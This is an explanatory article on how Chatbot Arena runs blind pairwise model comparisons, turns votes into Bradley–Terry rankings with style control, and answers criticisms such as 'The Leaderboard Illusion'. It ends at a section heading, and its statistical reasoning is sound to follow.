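# Chatbot Arena and blind pairwise voting: what sending two models the same messages can and cannot measure

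## What happens in a Chatbot Arena battle?

Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A visitor types a message, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators use the votes to compute a ranking, called the leaderboard, which AI companies widely cite. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, working in a collective called LMSYS, opened the site in April 2023. A company now runs it, and it has been called Arena since January 2026.

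When the site opened, most tests of language models were fixed sets of questions with an answer key. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and GSM-8K consists of arithmetic word problems. A program marks the answers, so these tests cost little to run and anyone can repeat them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the platform, acknowledges both advantages but lists several limitations. People ask chatbots open questions, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of how well a model handles those. The questions in a fixed test can also end up in the text that developers use to train new models, a problem called contamination, and a high score may then reflect memory. For many complex tasks, nobody can write an answer key at all.

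Other projects had either fresh questions or a way to judge responses without an answer key, but not both. Programming contests such as Codeforces supply new problems every week, but those problems have checkable answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use a strong model to approximate human preferences, but their questions are fixed. Chatbot Arena took new questions from users and had the same users judge the responses. According to the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the developers also wanted a method that could rank a new model after relatively few trials, even if many pairs of models had never been compared directly, because new models were coming out every week.

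In its first week, the site collected 4,700 valid votes on nine open models, and LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, ranked first. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, covering more than 50 models and over 100 languages, though 77% of the material was in English. In September 2024, LMSYS moved the project to its own site to give it more independence (LMSYS, 2024). The project became a company in April 2025, founded by Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, and was called LMArena until its latest name change.

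Arena had a little over three million votes when it was incorporated. In June 2026 Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million visitors a month. At most about 12% of conversations therefore included a vote. On the same day Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported only "more than 10 million" comparisons. The company's own figure is safer, since Arena (2026) had already counted 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026. By October 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and Arena put its traffic at tens of millions of visits a month. The site is free to use. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to AI labs, the kind of company whose models it ranks.

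### From the first message to the vote

In a battle, two anonymous models answer the same person, who then votes. The person starts with an empty text box. Chiang and colleagues preset no prompts because they wanted the questions to be as varied as people's real use of chatbots.

When the person sends the first message, the server draws two models at random, but not with equal probability. In the interface code that LMSYS published in the spring of 2024, each model had a weight. Claude 3 Opus, with a weight of 4, was four times as likely to be picked first as Llama 2 13B, with a weight of 1. For some models the developers also listed preferred opponents, often of similar strength, and about half the time the second model came from that list. Chiang and colleagues wanted more votes on near-equal pairs because their results are the hardest to predict. The server then chose at random which model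 went on the left, so a general habit of favouring the left-hand column would help no particular model.

Both answers then appear in parallel columns under the headings Model A and Model B. The original page had four buttons:

- A is better
- B is better
- Tie
- Both are bad

The separate "tie" and "both are bad" options distinguish cases that a single "no preference" option would combine, since two excellent answers can be as hard to rank as two useless ones. Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers instead of scoring them out of ten because they thought it would be very hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading scale. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine but still be able to say which of two answers they prefer. Voters who can't decide after the first pair of answers can keep sending messages until they prefer one model.

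Only after the vote do the models' names appear. Arena then feeds the vote into a statistical model that estimates each competitor's strength.

The models' names appear only after the vote because a voter who knew that a response came from a famous company might judge it more generously. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anonymity is meant to remove that kind of bias, and votes cast with the names visible don't affect the official rankings. Voters occasionally learn little from the names, because developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames. "Nano-Banana", for example, later became publicly known as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

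Voting is blind only if the answers don't reveal which models wrote them. A user can ask both models who built them, and a model may well answer truthfully. Under the rules on the original page, a vote would not count if a model's identity had been revealed this way. To enforce this, Chiang and colleagues used a keyword search to filter out conversations that contained model names such as GPT and Claude or company names such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This filter may discard a harmless conversation in which a student asks about the history of OpenAI, and it cannot detect when a regular visitor recognises a model by its characteristic phrases or frequent use of bullet points. The blinding is therefore good but imperfect, and it depends partly on voters not trying to identify the models.

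### One text box, two histories

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. In an ordinary chat program, the model keeps nothing between turns. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the earlier messages and replies along with the new message. That earlier material is the model's history, and it is the model's only record of the conversation so far.

In the 2024 code, a battle has one text box but a separate conversation record for each model. When the person presses Enter, the program adds the same text to both records, requests a reply from each model based on its own record, and stores each reply only in that model's record.

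Suppose someone sends a message, $u_1$, asking how a sourdough starter works. Model A replies with an explanation, $a_1$, and model B with a different one, $b_1$. The person finds both hard to follow, so they send a second message, $u_2$, asking for something shorter that a ten-year-old could understand. The models reply with $a_2$ and $b_2$.

| Turn | What the server sends to model A | What the server sends to model B | What then appears on the person's screen |
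|---|---|---|---|
| First | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$ |
| Second | $u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2$ | $u_1,\ b_1,\ u_2$ | $a_2$ and $b_2$ |

On the first turn the two inputs are identical. On the second they differ in one item, the model's own first reply. Model A shortens its own explanation and model B shortens its own. Neither model receives a word of what the other wrote, or any sign that a second model is taking part, unless the person happens to mention it. The same pattern holds however long the battle runs. On turn $t$ the histories are

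$$h^A_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad h^B_t = (u_1, b_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, b_{t-1}),$$

and the server sends each model its own history followed by the shared new message $u_t$. The user's half of the conversation is the same in both columns, word for word. Only the person has read everything, and from the second turn on the person writes each message after reading both sets of replies.

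The rest of the 2024 interface also kept the two conversations in sync. If a message was too long, the program shortened it once and sent the same text to both models. If the moderation filter flagged a message, both models got the same replacement text. The "Regenerate" button discarded the latest reply on both sides, and the turn limit stopped both conversations at once. The page had no control for sending a message to only one model.

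When the person voted, the program stored a single record with the choice, the two models' names and both full conversations. The record doesn't show which turns the person based the vote on. After a five-turn battle, they may have been judging only the last pair of answers or the whole of both conversations.

This ambiguity affected a minority of the early votes. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Every battle has at least one turn, so at most about three in ten can have had a second, and most votes compared two answers to a single message.

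The code documents the original site, which Arena has since rebuilt. The podcast Latent Space discussed the move from Gradio, a toolkit for building quick demonstrations, to React, a standard framework for commercial websites. Arena's own instructions to users are the best guide to how a battle runs today.

### Carrying on before and after a vote

Which models receive a follow-up message now depends on whether the person has voted. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, follow-up messages go to the same two models until the person votes, as in the sourdough case above. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new anonymous pair for the next response, even if the person stays in the same chat.

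So two people can each write five messages in one chat window and produce quite different data. Someone who votes only at the end casts one vote on two five-turn conversations, while someone who votes after every answer gets a newly drawn pair of models each time and casts five votes.

In 2023, people could keep talking to the same two models after voting, with the models' names shown, and LMSYS excluded any later votes from its analysis. Arena now gives people a new anonymous pair after each vote, so their later votes can count too. This produces more usable votes per session, but people can't continue with the pair they had been talking to.

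Arena's public guidance is less clear about what history a newly drawn model receives. According to Arena's *How It Works*, people can "keep chatting in the same conversation" after a vote, which suggests that the earlier messages are passed on. But Arena also warns users that their previous context "may not carry over" when they switch between matchups. This is a small nuisance for voters, but it matters a good deal to anyone analysing the votes, because a model that joins partway through a conversation may be working from replies that another model wrote.

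### Battles and the other ways of using the site

Visitors can also use Arena without entering a battle. In side-by-side mode, they choose two models by name and compare them. In direct chat, they talk to one model of their choice and there is no vote. Arena keeps the prompts from both modes and any side-by-side votes for research, but doesn't use them for the leaderboards because the models are not anonymous.

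In February 2026 Arena described an experiment in which a battle occasionally appears in the middle of a direct chat. The person votes and then returns to the direct chat. Such a battle can begin after several messages have already been exchanged, and the person, unlike someone who opens battle mode, did not set out to compare models.

Arena also uses this format for its web development, image, video and search leaderboards. It has a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, but ranks them by another method. Public bodies, including the French Ministry of Culture, have adopted blind comparison too. The ministry's site, compar:IA, has gathered 226,277 votes and is starting pilots in Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark.

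## How do votes become a ranking, and what can distort it?

Arena estimates every model's strength from all the votes together, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Win rate alone would overrate a model that mostly faced weak opponents, and no two models face the same opponents because models are continually added and removed.

### Strengths from votes

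The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor $i$ a single number, its strength $b_i$. The chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_i - b_j)}}.$$

If two models have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. As the difference grows, the stronger model's chance approaches 100% without reaching it. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so only the differences matter. To get the Arena score, Arena multiplies each strength by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant, which puts the scores on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive votes.

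Nobody can observe a strength directly, so a program has to work back from the votes. It uses maximum likelihood: among all possible sets of strengths, it looks for the set that would have made the actual votes most probable. In symbols, it maximises

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \ln P(\text{winner beats loser}).$$

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats model C in 70 of 100, and no voter compares A with C. If $p$ is the chance that A beats B, their votes contribute $60 \ln p + 40 \ln(1-p)$ to the sum, which is highest at $p = 0.6$. The gap in strength between A and B is then $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.405$, or about 70 Arena points. The same calculation for B and C gives $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.847$, or about 147 points. Adding the two gaps gives the gap between A and C. This is the same as multiplying the odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, which gives 3.5 to 1, so A should beat C about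 78% of the time.

Now suppose that A and C do meet 100 times, and A wins only 60. No set of strengths can produce win rates of 60% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C. Maximum likelihood gives 53%, 63% and 67% instead, each off by about seven percentage points. Real models could produce such results if, for example, C were unusually good at the kind of question that A handles badly.

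The formula assumes that each model has one strength, whatever the conversation, which can hide large differences between topics. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. In Arena points, those are gaps of almost 590 and about 23. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

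A single overall score is therefore an average over the mix of conversations voters happened to bring. Arena partly addresses this by fitting separate leaderboards for categories such as coding, mathematics and particular languages. Each category score is still an average over the conversations in that category, and the basic formula doesn't account for how far into a conversation a vote came or what the model had already said.

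### Why Arena gave up Elo

At first LMSYS used the Elo system, which updates both models' ratings after every game. If a model's expected result was $E$ and its actual result was $S$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), its rating moves by $K(S-E)$. The constant $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. Updating this way suits chess, where recent games should count for more because players improve and decline.

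With language models, the Elo ratings were unstable. Chiang and colleagues tried to find a better $K$, then shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the resulting ratings. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide. In late 2023 they switched to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS had a record of every battle, so it did not need a method that works one game at a time. A released model also normally stays the same, so the order of the votes should not matter.

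That last point holds only roughly for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change them without notice. When Chiang and colleagues separated two dated versions of GPT-4 that they had previously counted as one, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters might have preferred the older version, or their questions might have changed. To check, the Arena's developers put the March version back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

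### What a tie tells the formula

The basic formula covers only wins and losses. Chiang and colleagues extended it by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the predicted percentages include wins plus half the ties. Ties therefore narrow the gaps between scores. If A and B also tied 50 times in the example above, A's total would be 85 out of 150, or 57%, and the gap would shrink from about 70 points to 47.

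That is sensible if a tie means that the two models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They went through each of three public collections of Arena battles in date order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the results. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws among the results to predict.

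Ignoring draws improved predictions under all four rating systems tested. The relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen battles did not help, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer votes.

They also looked for what makes a draw likely. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 battles on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unequal pairs. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both answer "Paris", so the tie is little evidence of how good either model is.

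The effect on rankings is probably modest. On battles between search models, for instance, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Tang and colleagues tested a version that updates after each vote, whereas Arena fits all its votes at once, so the improvement may not carry over to the official scores. Still, a large supply of easy questions can make models look closer in those scores than they would on hard questions.

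### Which models meet, and which votes count

Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing which models to compare by how much one more vote on a pair would reduce the uncertainty about the result. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the hundredth vote on a pair reduces it much less than the second. The rule therefore favours pairs with few votes, and it also favours closely matched pairs.

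In a simulation built on 213,576 real votes, this pairing rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a set precision, about 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random pairing. To estimate the models' strengths, which determine the leaderboard, it needed 16,400 votes, only about 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random pairing.

The program weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair of models appears, so that frequent pairs don't dominate the fit. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The change widened the confidence intervals because the result now depends more on votes from rarer pairs.

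Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for users' experience. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. Arena says its weighting keeps scores unbiased however it sets these chances. Weighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't supply missing votes, such as those comparing a model that Arena retired last year with others on this year's questions.

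Arena also discards some votes before calculating the rankings. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of votes it keeps for each of the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all submitted votes. It uses a language model to detect prompts meant to reveal the competitors' identities, and this flags less than 4% of votes. People can try to manipulate the rankings by voting dishonestly, and in September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

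### What the gaps at the top mean

Each score is an estimate, so Arena publishes it with a confidence interval that accounts for chance in which votes came in. Until July 2025, Arena computed the interval by randomly resampling the votes many times and recalculating the scores each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same result with far less computing. The intervals remain valid when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe voters exactly, but they then apply to the single strength that best fits the votes, and a model may still do much better or worse on a particular kind of conversation.

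Since November 2025 Arena has listed models strictly in order of score and given each one a range of possible ranks beside it. The ends of the range are

- best rank: 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
- worst rank: 1 plus the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

The table shows the top ten that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported for the last week of November 2026 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Applying Arena's rule to these rounded figures gives the last column.

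| Model | Company | Score and interval | Votes | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 3 |
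| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 4 |

Any of four models could be the best of the ten, and any of the next five could be third. More votes would narrow the confidence intervals, but halving an interval takes roughly four times as many votes.

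Even a gap that the votes clearly establish can make little difference to a user. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of decisive votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over the second model comes to 51%, and its 26-point lead over the tenth comes to 54%. In early September, 15 points separated first place from tenth in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led that table with 1507 points. By late November it had lost only three points but had dropped to sixth place.

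The gaps mean more lower down the ranking. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 427 models and draws on 9.2 million votes. It includes Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, which Gemini 4 Carbon should beat 78% of the time. Arena can separate models of different classes with confidence, but it provides little evidence about which of the current leaders a particular person would prefer.

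### Do voters agree with experts?

More votes reduce random error, but they don't help if voters consistently overlook the same faults. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues checked for this by asking graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They looked up factual claims with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

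In comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B, the original voters agreed with one expert in 73% of cases and with the other in 78%, while the experts agreed with each other in 90%. In comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the voters agreed with the experts in 74% and 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79%. Chiang and colleagues attributed the disagreements between experts mostly to questions with no single right answer. They thought the voters agreed with the experts less often mainly because the voters made mistakes and missed factual errors.

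Those mistakes made the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B look smaller but didn't change the winner. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, whereas the experts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. This is useful evidence about the votes of that period, but it doesn't settle how well voters can separate today's leading models, which are much closer in strength than those pairs were and whose errors may be harder to spot. Chiang and colleagues also expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose tastes may differ from those of other chatbot users.

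### Separating style from substance

A voter may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, or because it is longer and has neat headings. The developers tried to separate these influences in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post that introduced style control. They added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = b_A - b_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4.$$

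Each $z$ measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headings, number of bold passages or number of lists. Each $\gamma$ is a coefficient that the program estimates along with the strengths, and it shows how much that feature sways voters. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are, say, the lengths of the two answers, $z$ is a normalised version of

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra words are barely noticeable when one answer has 500 words and the other 520, but they double an answer of 20 words. (The real calculation counts tokens, the word fragments that language models process.)

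Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit on the normalised length scale added about 43 Arena points, enough to give the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

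The correction changed the order considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Before the correction, small models that wrote long, well-formatted answers had ranked level with much larger ones.

The method can overcorrect. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and may also be more likely to be right. The program detects only that long answers win, so it may attribute to length some of the wins that came from careful reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Style may also deserve to count, since a person who finds a well-organised answer easier to use isn't making a mistake.

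Arena still uses style control through Arena-Rank, its open-source ranking software. For the search leaderboard, it went back to the formula without style control in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Arena has since added other terms to its ranking formula for votes cast in the middle of a direct chat, where the earlier context can favour one of the models.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

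Weights and extra terms can correct for some features of the votes, but not for developers' choices about which results to publish. Those choices were a central complaint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined two million battles, covering 243 models and 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that some of them had submitted models. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

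The best-known finding concerns private tests. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 unreleased variants to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. A company could test many variants under codenames and then publish a score for only the best one. Even if all the variants were equally good, some would get lucky with their voters, and the highest of several estimates is on average too high:

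$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat b_k\big].$$

To see how this works on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

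LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

The size of this effect is harder to determine. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but give its size as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

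Eleven points is close to what luck alone would produce. An interval of ±10, such as Gemini 4 Carbon had after 4,255 votes, implies a standard error of about 5 points. Of 50 equally good models, the luckiest would on average score a little over two standard errors too high, which is roughly 11 points. That matters at the top, where 11 points currently separate third place from tenth. The larger simulated gains come mostly from real differences between variants. LMArena thinks it is good if tests help companies find their best model, but a company that tries 27 variants on Arena's voters will find the one those voters like best, which may not be the best for anyone else.

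The two sides also disagreed about whether every provider could test models privately. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena said that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Even if private testing is open to every provider, it may still mainly benefit companies with many variants to test.

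### Who receives the data

A developer also receives more of the public's questions when its model appears in more battles. Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest rate for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience.

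Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data over the whole period and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected that the paper understated the share of open models by leaving out those with downloadable weights, such as Llama, and put the correct figure at 40.9%. The paper's own breakdown lists 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, or 38.6% together, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

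Training on Arena conversations improved a model's results on Arena prompts in an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training material. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with a language model as judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, respectively. Their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU went from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't extend to general knowledge. Questions also recur on the site, with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appearing again, word for word, in January.

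LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment didn't measure Arena scores directly. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold once a developer trains specifically for this kind of prompt. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data raises a model's Arena score, but it doesn't show by how many points.

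### Models that stop appearing

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, most of them without announcement. These included 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

A retired model keeps its old votes, which can distort the ranking if the questions people ask change. English prompts, for example, fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with four models and two kinds of task. Most early battles involved the first task and most later ones the second. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order, including the positions of the models that stayed, because their scores still rested partly on old results against the removed model.

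They also warned that removing enough models could split the rest into groups that no votes connect, either directly or through common opponents. Bradley–Terry then can't rank one group against the other. Because both arguments use invented win rates, they show what could go wrong but not how far off the real leaderboard was. In its reply, LMArena didn't dispute the count of removed models, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

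### What Arena changed, and who pays it

Arena has since kept that promise and publicly lists every model it retires from battles. Since September 2025, it has also labelled the score of any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. LMArena originally proposed this only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to all models tested anonymously before release but sets no specific vote threshold. A developer who wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

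Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on how many variants a developer can test, such as three at a time. Arena did neither. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. They cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also gives developers conversation data from the private tests to help them improve their models, so developers who run more tests still learn more.

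The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of Arena's adjustments. The current version omits the example but still allows Arena to make adjustments.

Arena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025 to give customers detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin reported that the service's annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. This revenue depends on how much customers use the service and doesn't recur automatically, so Arena needs repeat business from companies whose models it ranks. Angelopoulos describes the work as transparent and open evaluation.

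The arrangement is a conflict of interest, though that alone doesn't show that any payment has changed a score. The problems that Singh and colleagues described can't have come from it, because their data end months before the service began. Outsiders can check part of Arena's work, because the ranking code and some of the votes are public. They can't rerun the full leaderboard from those votes, and they can't see the scores of variants that a developer tested and never released.

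## Why send both models the same message?

Most of the problems described so far arise in how Arena chooses models, filters votes and publishes scores. The comparison within a single battle is more reliable, largely because of the shared-input design, in which both models receive every message the user writes, word for word.

Suppose each visitor talked to only one model and rated it out of ten, and model A averaged 7.4 and model B 7.0. Model A may be better, but its visitors may also have asked easier questions or read the answers less carefully. The averages alone aren't enough to determine what caused the difference.

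This is a real danger because people ask different things and models have different strengths. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. It gives the example of men asking more questions about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak. GPT-4 would then seem to appeal less to men, even though the difference came from the subject.

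In their data, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did. The small open model Zephyr 7B ranked high when people raised controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall.

Giving both models the same question would not be enough for a fair comparison if a different person judged each answer. Kirk and colleagues found that very different people sometimes wrote nearly identical prompts but still differed in which answers they liked. In one group of these prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

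In a battle, one person judges both answers at the same time, so an easy question or a bad mood affects how that person judges both. The server also draws the models only after the person sends the first message, so nobody can tailor that message to either model.

### How much noise pairing removes

Arena could also avoid systematic unfairness by assigning each visitor one model at random. The two groups of visitors would then be alike on average, but any two actual groups would still differ by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same ten-point gap is stronger evidence if both candidates took the same exam.

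Statisticians call this a paired design. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, the researcher gives both systems the same tasks and calculates the difference between their scores on each one. On Arena, each comparison is based on one person and one message.

A short calculation gives the size of the benefit. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be how good a person finds the two answers, on some numerical scale. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the standard deviations of these scores, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is

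$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B.$$

If separate groups of people judge the two models, the scores are unrelated, so the last term is zero. If the same people judge both, the last term reduces the variance whenever $r$ is positive.

If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.6 (an illustrative value, not one from Arena's data), the paired variance is $1 + 1 - 1.2 = 0.8$, compared with 2.0 for separate groups.

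Each score is the sum of two parts. One reflects the question and the person, such as an easy topic or a generous marker, and has a variance of 0.6. The other reflects the particular answer and has a variance of 0.4. When the same person judges both answers to a question, subtracting one score from the other cancels the first part, so the difference has a variance of $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. With separate groups, the first parts are independent and don't cancel, so the variance is $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0$.

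Suppose that 100 people each judge both models. The variance of their average difference is $0.8/100 = 0.008$. To get the same precision from separate groups, each group needs 250 people, since $2.0/250$ is also 0.008. That makes 500 people in total, five times as many.

For other correlations, with equal variances, the ratio is $2/(1-r)$:

| Correlation between the two scores | People needed with separate groups, per person needed with pairing |
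|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

Even with no correlation, pairing halves the number of people needed, because each person judges two answers. Each person also reads twice as much, so this halving doesn't reduce the total number of answers read. In the example, that total is 200 with pairing and 500 without, which is two and a half times as many.

Tests with right and wrong answers give some idea of how large the correlation might be. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on such tests. The variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually about equal to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, separate groups would need four times as many people. The correlation may be different for human preferences, but the illustrative figure of 0.6 is at least not unreasonable.

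*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free", but it occurs only if the two models tend to do well on the same questions. If one model did well on exactly the questions the other did badly on, their scores would be negatively correlated, and the difference between them would vary more than if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

Arena doesn't record $Y_A$ or $Y_B$, only which answer the person preferred, which shows whether the difference was positive or negative. The smaller variance still helps because it makes the better model more likely to win each vote. Suppose model A's answers are half a unit better on average and the scores follow a bell curve. With the paired variance of 0.8, A wins 71% of the time. If one person scored A on one question and a different person scored B on another, A would have the higher score only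 64% of the time.

Pairing cancels out a voter's general generosity, which applies to both answers, but not a preference for short answers, which will favour the terser model in battle after battle. Several votes from one person give less information than the same number of votes from different people. Miller shows a similar effect on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, where accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

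### Why it suits a crowd

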